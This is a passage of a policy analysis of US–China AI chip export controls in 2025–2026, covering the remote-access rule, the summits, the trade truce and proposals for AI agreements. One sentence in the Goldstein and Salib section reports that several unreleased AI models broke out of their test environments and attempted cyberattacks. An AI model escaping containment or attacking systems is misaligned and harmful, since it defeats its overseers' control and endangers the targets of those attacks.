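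Chinese companies wanted the chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports testimony to a congressional committee that the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft conditions in early 2026, that Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, and that Nvidia's chief lawyer then relayed their position to American officials. It is unclear whether the department changed anything as a result. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the department approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Some were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military.

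Beijing was much less keen. It blocked the first shipments, later capped purchases by the few approved companies, and kept promoting domestic chips. Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold H200s in the first half of the year, according to The Korea Times. The 900,000 approvals are therefore a poor measure of how many chips China received. Some certainly arrived, because a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist.

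### The summits of May and September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. According to the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, Trump avoided confrontation over AI at both meetings because he was wary of upsetting the détente and harming a technology boom that the American economy increasingly depends on. The May meeting is better known for China's pledge to buy Boeing aircraft.

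In September the heads of Nvidia and AMD sat at the presidents' table at the White House state dinner, but chip controls barely figured in the summit talks. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the US had taken all national-security export controls "off the table". China's foreign ministry listed eight results from the summit, including a dialogue on AI risks, and did not mention export controls. At AI safety talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials had made progress conditional on relaxing those controls. Greer said they did not raise the controls at the AI talks before the September summit.

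The Korea Times offers two explanations for the silence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Beijing has become more confident in its own chip industry. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says each government faces powerful domestic groups that would attack any concession. Beijing's caps on H200 purchases fit Chan's view, since a government that urgently needed American chips would hardly ration them. But Chinese developers were training some of their largest models on rented American chips in Southeast Asia at the time, and Beijing could wait partly because they still had that access.

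The September summit led to a two-month extension of the truce, to 10 January 2027, which Bessent announced on 24 September. On 9 November, the last day of its original suspension of the Affiliates Rule, BIS extended that suspension to match. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS left the rule unchanged and put off considering the public comments on it.

Triolo warned in September that Chinese officials would treat any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement and retaliate strongly, a prediction that was tested eight weeks later.

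### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS had long told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import. On 16 November, BIS released a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later.

The rule applies to the supplier of the hardware. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in certain countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists these as 24 countries under US arms embargo, including China and Russia, plus Macau. The location of a company's ultimate parent also counts, so a Chinese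 company cannot avoid the rule by signing through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If 750 H100s ran for ninety days at 40 per cent of their peak, they would complete about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 8 bits, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ at 16 bits. The limit is low, since a cluster of 10,000 would complete more than ten times as many in the same period. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the threshold amount in a low-volume order without a licence.

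BIS anticipated that operators might split a large cluster into small ones. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents a Chinese developer 500 H100s at each of two sites in Johor, neither of which exceeds the threshold. If the operator connects the sites so that they share work as a single system, BIS adds them together and the operator needs a licence. The same applies if the developer goes through a reseller, or if a company from a third country uses the chips to train a model on the developer's behalf. The developer could apparently still rent 500 chips at each of several unconnected sites, but would struggle to combine them for one large training run.

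Chips that have already left the United States are also covered. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its permission, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Suppliers must collect evidence of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

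Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. An operator in Johor will mostly fear losing access to the next generation of chips. BIS also maintains that an older rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies in that position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deals contestable.

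BIS now separately requires a licence to send advanced chips, whatever their intended use, to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped, to whom and with how much TPP (National Law Review, 2026). The exemption does not cover renting out the chips, so an American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a licence but needs one to rent a thousand H100s there to a Chinese developer.

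The renting rule has its own narrow exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which companies such as online shops and social media firms use to rank or suggest products and content. The system must do nothing else, and the supplier must report the arrangement. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. Katten found a contradiction, because the rule's preamble indicates that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

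BIS also tightened its rules for factories that make advanced chips for outside designers. It presumes that such a chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise, and it has now removed some ways of showing this for designers with links to China or the five countries. This could make it harder for a Chinese designer to order from TSMC through an intermediary.

How much compute China loses depends largely on licensing. BIS still presumes that it will refuse most direct sales to China, but it will review applications to rent compute to Chinese companies case by case. It could therefore approve much of the existing rental business, or very little, without changing the rule. The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of it without the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had supported that would give it clear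 authority over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which wrote it and directed its release. Bessent had pushed for the rule for months, while Lutnick, whose department contains the bureau, had favoured a less restrictive approach. Two events then strengthened Bessent's position. The Republicans lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Her former company, Megaspeed of Singapore, was already under US investigation for allegedly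 diverting Nvidia chips to China, and denies wrongdoing. Rush Doshi, a China official in the Biden White House, said the affair drove the new rule. Since Bessent had already been pressing for months, the affair more likely determined the rule's timing than its contents.

### Beijing's response

The timing was awkward for both presidents, who were about to meet in Shenzhen. When reporters asked Trump on the day the rule came out about the split in his cabinet, he said it made little sense to offend Beijing right before a visit, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports.

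China objected the next day. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" that went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two heads of state, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

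Nobody outside the two governments can check that complaint. The United States did not publicly promise in Busan to refrain from new chip controls, and Greer had said in September that such controls were not part of the negotiation. If Triolo describes their view correctly, Chinese officials understood the truce to rule out any new restrictions. There is no joint text, so each government can keep its own interpretation.

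Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and China's account of the meeting did not mention them either. According to CNA, Xi said the two countries should manage the differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation. Trump said they had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade on each side, though that deal had still been unfinished the week before. In a Fox News interview the same week, he suggested Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

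Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed, as PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports. Three days later, with Trump's support, Nvidia reinstated Huang, one of the most prominent American advocates of selling chips to China.

China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States lapse on 27 November. Instead, the commerce ministry announced on 24 November that it would extend the suspension to 27 January 2027. The new date brings the suspension roughly into line with the rest of the truce, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

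The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* gives several explanations for this restraint. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, said Beijing knew that practices differed among American agencies and was waiting to see what Washington decided. China's response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a crisis, with a leadership congress due in 2027. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it early as a signal to Trump.

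Zhou's explanation seems the most useful because it can be tested. If China is waiting to measure the damage, its restraint should last only while American enforcement is light. The rule has already had some effect on trade. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended certain shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

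### The position in early December 2026

Congress is now examining how strictly the United States will enforce its controls. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites four anonymous people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement arm. They allege that dozens of investigations into the suspected transfer of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, and that investigators began passing cases to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesman called the claim of interference completely false. It is easier to verify that the department added no company to a trade blacklist for 18 months, until November 2026, when it did so under pressure from Congress.

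The Senate Banking Committee has scheduled a hearing on the chip approvals for 10 December. Lutnick agreed to testify after the committee's Republican chairman threatened him with a subpoena. IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'* reports, however, that the White House has not confirmed whether he will appear that day or separately. Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be the two leaders' fourth meeting of the year and probably the last before the truce runs out.

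| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2026 | Senate hearing on US approvals of chip sales to China |
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami |
| End of December 2026 | Greer expects to finish an investigation of industrial overcapacity that could lead to new tariffs on China |
| 10 January 2027 | Expiry of the tariff relief and of the suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and China's October 2025 rare-earth rules |
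| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close on the remote-access rule |
| 27 January 2027 | Expiry of China's suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for data centres already serving Chinese companies to obtain licences |

The Affiliates Rule will return automatically when its suspension ends unless BIS acts. Congress could add further strain by passing the MATCH Act, a bill to make allies such as Japan and the Netherlands restrict more of their chipmaking equipment. The bill is now part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that measures of this kind are likely to be "a pretty big red line" for China.

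The remote-access deadline falls more than five weeks after the truce expires. Unless BIS decides the large applications early, Beijing will have to choose whether to renew the truce before it knows how much rented compute its companies will lose.

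## Whether chip access helps or hinders trade de-escalation

People who say that selling chips to China helps relations may mean that it improves the mood of trade talks and wins concessions on tariffs or minerals. Or they may be making the much larger claim that access to chips could be exchanged for reciprocal limits on AI. The events of 2025 and 2026 are evidence only about trade talks, because neither government publicly offered to exchange chips for a limit on AI.

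### Selling chips to buy calm

The Trump administration argues for selling American chips to China because Beijing wants them and will give something in return, such as rare-earth magnets. This works only if Beijing values the chips highly and offers something it would otherwise have withheld.

The H20 is the best example, but administration officials disagree about whether it was part of a trade. Lutnick called the chip part of the deal for magnets. Bessent had told the Senate after the London talks that there would be no such exchange, according to *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium suspects a different swap. The day before the H20 decision, China's competition regulator conditionally approved the takeover of Ansys, an American engineering-software company, by Synopsys, which makes chip-design software. Washington had recently restricted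 chip-design software and then relented. Beijing may have approved the takeover in return for that restraint, though Rhodium infers this mainly from the timing.

Chip sales were evidently not necessary to calm trade tensions, and the H200 sales were not enough to win a concession. Trump later obtained a truce in Busan without offering any chips, then approved the H200 six weeks afterward with no visible return. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, saw little strategic logic in that sequence. In November 2026 Washington tightened its rules, and eight days later China extended its suspension of the minerals ban.

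The November case is weaker evidence than the other two. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the remote-access rule as designed to avoid antagonising China too much. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* raises the possibility that Beijing is betting it can talk Trump into loosening controls again. If Beijing expects the rule to go unenforced, it has little reason to break the truce over it.

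In Busan, Beijing did bargain for the suspension of a new restriction. Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026) reports that Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, predicted in January 2026 that the Trump–Xi deal would prevent any significant change to the controls that year. He was right about new restrictions for ten months. The truce seems to have depended more on Washington leaving the controls alone than on it selling more chips.

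Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, warns that through this restraint Washington may be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. Postponing threats can also weaken them. One contributor to *Chips and Soybeans*, a ChinaFile exchange among China specialists, made this complaint about the 90-day pauses in American tariffs.

### Keeping China dependent

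Nvidia argues that the United States is safer if Chinese developers build on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the aim was to get them "addicted to the American AI stack". This dependence comes mostly from software. Developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving them to Huawei's chips takes time and introduces bugs. Each Nvidia sale also deprives Huawei of revenue and of a customer who would have reported problems with its chips.

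*The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, extends the argument to rented chips. It contends that Chinese access to data centres abroad was a deliberate trade-off, which drew business away from China's chip factories and gave the United States a possible way to see data passing through friendly territory. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in Chinese access, since its chief executive has put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026).

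Rhodium identified several assumptions behind this policy. Chinese companies must care more about Nvidia's better products than about political pressure to buy Chinese ones, and Beijing must let them choose. Washington must also keep its controls on chipmaking equipment. Without them, Huawei could expand despite competition from Nvidia.

The assumption about Beijing has proved the least accurate. Even before the H20 dispute, China had energy-efficiency rules that technically barred the chip, and the government later discouraged purchases of the H20 and capped purchases of the H200. The assumption about companies has proved more accurate. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s, and they have smuggled or rented chips they could not buy. GZERO Media argues that this refutes Nvidia's position, because China already depends on American chips and is still investing heavily in its own.

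Dependence may not last, either. Huawei has been working on software that would let CUDA programs run on its Ascend chips. Rhodium compares this with Huawei's phones, which supported Android apps while developers wrote new versions for Huawei's own system, then dropped Android in 2024. Estevez objects that American chips give China a foundation for building its own industry, and adds that Nvidia has plenty of other countries to sell to.

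China's dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if Washington might stop selling them, but that risk is also Beijing's best reason to buy from Huawei. The H20 ban of April 2025 showed Chinese buyers that the risk was real, and three months later officials in Washington were boasting about getting China addicted to American technology. Rhodium thought such talk would strengthen the hardliners in Beijing.

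How much this matters depends partly on how quickly AI advances. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, traces the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If AI systems can soon build their successors unaided, and the first country to get there gains a decisive lead, denying chips for a few years could be worth any amount of lost business. If the effects come gradually, market share and long-term dependence matter more. Brookings' *If Superintelligence Isn't Imminent* defends looser controls on the assumption that the effects will be gradual, and argues that a control must be weighed against interests such as global market dominance.

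### Fixed ceilings and sliding scales

Supporters of selling still have to decide which chips to sell. A fixed performance ceiling, which Rhodium calls "freeze-in-place", becomes more restrictive every year without any new rule, because the best chips keep improving. The October 2023 ceiling was less than a third of the H100's total processing performance, and it is about an eighth of the B200's. This approach suited the Biden administration, which wanted the widest possible lead.

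A sliding scale lets the performance ceiling on American chips sold to China rise, and its effect depends on what the ceiling is tied to. In the version Rhodium describes, it is tied to the performance of Chinese chips. Once Huawei can supply a given level of performance, banning American chips at that level only gives Huawei customers, so Washington lets Nvidia sell something slightly better. The flaw is that this gives Beijing an added reason to subsidise Huawei, because a better Chinese chip also obliges Washington to release a better American one.

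Trump's remark that China might get Blackwell chips once they are no longer the most advanced implies that export limits would loosen as American chips improve, and that Chinese progress would not speed this up. The chips China could import would stay about a generation behind the best American ones, but China could make up for their slower speed by buying more of them.

The January 2026 rule falls between these policies. Its limit is a fixed number, but BIS set it high enough to allow the H200, an ageing chip, and could raise it for the next one. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee approved that month, would take away much of this freedom. It would require BIS to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than the H200 and give each chamber of Congress 30 days to review and potentially block other sales.

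A fixed ceiling gives Washington a bargaining advantage because it can ask for something in return each time it raises the limit. If the ceiling rises automatically, Washington grants those increases in advance. China might prefer the automatic version because it would not have to offer new concessions for each generation of chips.

### Small and large sales

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that an American lead in compute depends as much on how many chips are sold as on how good they are. According to Institute for Progress figures it cites, China would probably have bought more than 2 million H200-class chips in a year without restrictions, and the American advantage in installed compute would have shrunk from more than tenfold to between 1.2-fold and fivefold. Selling a couple of hundred thousand chips would have left a large lead, and many of them would have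 replaced chips that Chinese companies were going to smuggle or rent.

Selling chips in small batches gives Washington more opportunities to bargain. US officials can limit how many chips an export licence covers, set when it expires, and revoke it. Phillips-Robins suggested that the Commerce Department approve a batch, wait for Beijing to ship rare earths or cooperate on trade, and only then approve another. Washington had done something similar in the Gulf. In May 2025, Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates partnerships involving millions of Nvidia chips. Six months later, the department had approved 35,000, reportedly in part because Lutnick was waiting for the Emiratis to make the investments they had promised.

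The method did not work as well with China. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 900,000 chips, and neither government has said that any batch depended on a Chinese promise. Beijing did most of the rationing. The Emiratis wanted chips badly and had few other suppliers, but the Chinese government was willing to make its own companies wait, so the United States gained little by releasing chips slowly.

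Chips that have already reached China give Washington no further leverage, because revoking a licence stops only future shipments. With rented chips, the operator can cut off the customer. Rhodium's scenario for a more transactional policy would channel Chinese demand for rented compute through the big American cloud companies. The November rule allows this because it does not cover data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point, but for now a Chinese company could in principle rent chips in northern Virginia that it is no longer allowed to rent in Johor. This form of access would be the easiest to offer in a bargain and withdraw if the bargain failed.

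Sales of any size make it harder for Washington to keep its allies' support for export controls. It has spent years asking Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up Chinese business for common security. Phillips-Robins expects them to ask why they should continue if America now profits from the trade. Dutch cooperation matters most, because China will find the Netherlands' lithography machines harder to replace than Nvidia's chips.

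### Whether the controls lose their value

Opponents of the controls argue that they provoke retaliation now and create a self-sufficient rival later. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, describes a scenario in which the controls mainly deprive companies like Nvidia of revenue while speeding China towards independence. It quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thinks the restrictions will make China the long-run winner unless AI changes something soon. If that is right, Washington should trade away its controls while Beijing still wants them gone.

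China retaliated against the memory controls of December 2024 and the Affiliates Rule by restricting minerals, but it did little more than protest the November remote-access rule. The breadth of the restrictions may explain the difference. The Affiliates Rule threatened subsidiaries in every industry, while the remote-access rule mostly affects a few large AI developers.

The controls' role in China's push for self-reliance is easy to overstate, because China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. Rhodium says the controls "turbocharged" that effort. CEPA's *US Chips and China* takes Beijing's reluctance to buy American chips as a sign that controls may slow China but cannot reverse its progress. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says that even with smuggling, the controls make AI development much more expensive for China. These positions are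 compatible, because controls can delay a competitor and greatly raise its costs without stopping it. In that case, their value as a bargaining chip depends on how long the delay lasts.

Rhodium's newest scenarios give a rough comparison between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. Under the transactional policy, the American advantage peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and then falls. Under strict enforcement, which would also withdraw the H200 licences, it doubles from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. By 2030 the outcome depends heavily on how well Chinese chip production does.

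| US advantage in 2030, according to Rhodium | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | fivefold | threefold |
| Strict enforcement | seventeenfold | fivefold |

Strict enforcement more than triples the advantage if Chinese production grows slowly, but increases it by only about two-thirds if production grows quickly. These scenarios come from one firm and rely on forecasts about factories that do not yet exist. They suggest that Washington could lose most of the benefit of withholding chips within four years, even if it enforced every rule.

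This makes chipmaking equipment more important than chips. Rhodium calls the equipment rules "foundational" because they limit what China can make for itself. It distinguishes them from "transactional" controls, which Washington imposes or lifts as it bargains. ICLE notes that some sceptics of chip controls want stricter equipment controls for the same reason. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China imported roughly 90 immersion lithography machines a year, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of that type. SMIC relies on these older machines. At that rate of imports, China could approach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade.

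Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, who wants to stop those imports, told ChinaTalk that a gradual restriction might be less likely than a sudden one to set off another rare-earth crisis. Nobody has tried a gradual restriction, though the MATCH Act would restrict exports of these machines.

### Chips against rare earths

Fear of retaliation may explain some of the calm since Busan. China can cut off rare earths and the United States can cut off advanced chips, so each has reason not to provoke the other. This resembles nuclear deterrence, except that both governments have already used these restrictions and seen the results. According to GZERO Media, China retaliated against the 2025 tariffs so effectively that Trump backed down. Rhodium's December analysis cites concern about retaliation as one reason Washington is unlikely to commit to strict enforcement.

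Deterrence of this kind requires each side to be able to hurt the other quickly and to know what the other will not tolerate. China can do harm faster, because a car factory without magnets can stop within weeks, whereas an AI developer without new chips keeps the ones it has and falls behind over months or years. It is also unclear what each side will tolerate. When BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, it evidently did not expect China to respond with its broadest mineral controls to date. The threat of mutual harm did not prevent that escalation, but it probably helped to end it within about a month.

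Each government is also trying to reduce the other's leverage over it. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* estimates that the United States will spend hundreds of billions of dollars over many years to duplicate part of the supply chain for rare earths and other critical minerals. China is spending heavily on chips. Whichever country finishes first will have less to fear from new restrictions, so the balance could become most dangerous just before one side succeeds. Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody’s Watching* says that Beijing's approach is changing, but that rare earths remain its preferred tool of retaliation.

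Even if the balance holds, it does nothing to limit AI, because fear of a mineral embargo gives neither government a reason to restrict its own AI development. The balance discourages both from interrupting trade, so China can keep buying and renting chips and the United States can keep building data centres.

### Saving the controls for an agreement on AI

If Washington hopes one day to negotiate limits on AI, it might want to keep its chip controls until then and relax them only in exchange. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, who met Communist Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories in Beijing, argues that the 2024 AI talks failed because the United States lacked leverage, and that it now has that leverage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former State Department expert on arms control with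 Russia, recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure. It judges that China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety.

Chip controls are useful as leverage only if Washington is willing to ease them in return for concessions, and many supporters of the controls would oppose that. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Washington should reject, as it did in 2024, any "chips for safety" deal that would ease controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, values the controls because a bigger lead over China would let American companies slow down without being overtaken. On that view, the controls are a substitute for an agreement with China, so giving them up to get one would defeat their purpose.

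It is also unclear when the lead would be large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that none of the people in Washington who wanted stricter controls before any slowdown had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead the country needed to be. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down, because new worries about China appear regardless of benchmark results.

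ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that Washington may not need to offer China concessions to get it to slow down. Chinese developers keep up partly by following American work closely. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, their Chinese competitors would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is correct, a Chinese promise to slow down is worth less to Washington than most people assume, so Washington has less reason to make concessions for one.

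### Goldstein and Salib's proposal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) propose using this leverage. They argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to secure a deal that binds both countries. Their subtitle describes the exchange as throttling for pacing. They were writing in October, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development and several unreleased models had recently broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

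An exchange like that requires more of Washington than maximum pressure does, because a threat can secure agreement only if the country making it will drop it afterwards. The premise about second place also counts against the simplest compute truce, a freeze at present stocks. That would leave China with perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute, which looks very much like the offer they expect Beijing to refuse.

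In an earlier article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain why the size of the gap matters. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot dead. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at the starting line, may reasonably run. If both start at the line, they should agree to cancel the race, because each faces a serious chance of death and would give up only the chance to win the prize.

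They then consider a race with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last, as it might be if AI speeds up its own development. Extra effort then benefits a clear leader most and level competitors least, especially since each can match the other. For countries near parity, they recommend a jointly run frontier laboratory, with profits and control divided equally, so that both would get the most powerful systems at the same time. Each government would need to see into the other's most advanced projects, but not every model.

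This reasoning creates a problem for the later proposal. The threat of throttling is strongest while the American lead is large, but that is also when a self-interested leader should keep running. If the gap closes, Washington has more reason to stop but less to threaten China with. Washington would need a reason unrelated to the prize to change its mind. The most plausible is a danger that the footrace leaves out, one that grows with speed and threatens both countries, such as models that nobody can control.

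### How Chinese analysts see the offer

Chinese commentators mostly describe talk of an AI slowdown as another form of containment. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) repeats comments that two of them made to Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, thinks American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade calls the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming lead. Both outlets belong to states with an interest in this reading, so the quotations are better evidence of the public line than of private opinion. The suspicion does have some basis, since Amodei called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China in the same September essay.

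Beall heard something similar in private. When he mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, his Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". The reply suggests a belief that arms control with a stronger rival contributes to the weaker side's defeat.

Other Chinese institutions are more positive. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the May summit with a new vision of "strategic stability" and a more pragmatic approach to AI. Chinese researchers were publishing about 60 per cent more papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to a column in Jewish World Review. The columnist concludes that Chinese officials already take the risks seriously, and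 that the difficulty is persuading them that safety is not a pretext for holding China back. Tighter chip controls may increase American leverage, but they also make Chinese officials harder to persuade.

China made the only known attempt to link chips to AI safety, at Geneva in 2024, but its officials had dropped it by September 2026. They may have expected another refusal, or rented chips may have made licences seem less urgent. If BIS enforces the November rule, access to rented chips will shrink, and Chinese officials may raise the chip controls again in the new AI dialogue.

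## What an agreement could limit

If the United States and China traded chip access for restraint in AI, they would have to choose what to restrain. Older arms control offers several models. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes treaties that keep a technology from spreading, treaties that cap how many weapons a country may own, bans on making a weapon at all, and rules about its use in war. Limits on compute vary similarly, from requiring each government only to tell the other what its developers are about to do, to stopping frontier training altogether.

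### Advance notice of large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation before it began. Each country would forbid runs above that threshold unless the developer had declared them and allowed monitoring. Developers could still train models of any size if they met these conditions. Daley does not suggest a number for the threshold.

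Each side would give up the ability to surprise the other. Daley thinks this could suit both governments if they expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last, because a government caught by surprise might need an expensive emergency programme. But a country that expects its lead to become decisive has no reason to give warning, so the agreement would appeal least to whoever is ahead.

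A developer could evade the rule by dividing a run among several companies or countries so that no part reached the threshold. It could also get better answers without a new run to declare, by letting a "reasoning" model compute for longer on each question. If a government learns of a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

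In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) treat notification as an early step towards much stricter limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than humans would threaten human survival. In the second of their five proposed stages, the two governments would notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, hardware and data centres, but not its weights or algorithms. Negotiations on caps would begin only in the third stage.

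### Chip exports

Under an export limit, governments count chips as they cross borders. In an agreement, unlike in the present American controls, both governments would follow the same rules about whom they sell to. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests copying the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of sensitive goods and enforce them through their own licensing offices. The paper proposes an international council that would decide which chips to control, sort buyers into classes and set quotas for them.

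Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, members could normally sell AI chips to one another if inspectors tracked the chips, and would normally refuse to sell to anyone else. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of an executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China.

This would overturn current American policy. As a member, China could buy Nvidia's best chips, while the United States kept a veto over the lithography machines that would let China make its own. But China would have a veto too, and the rule also covers sales between other members and within a single country. China could apparently stop ASML from supplying a new Intel factory in Arizona, which the United States would find very hard to accept.

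Export limits alone do not restrain a country that makes its own chips. The United States could refuse every foreign order and still build as many data centres as it wanted. Those outside the agreement could also rent chips they could not buy. Scher and colleagues would let them rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips, but mention a ban on rental as a stricter option.

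### The size of training runs

Most published proposals limit the total computation used in a training run. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives several reasons for choosing this quantity. Developers cannot train a model without compute, they can estimate the amount beforehand, and others can verify it afterwards. Only well-funded developers use enough to concern a regulator. The paper also warns that compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be.

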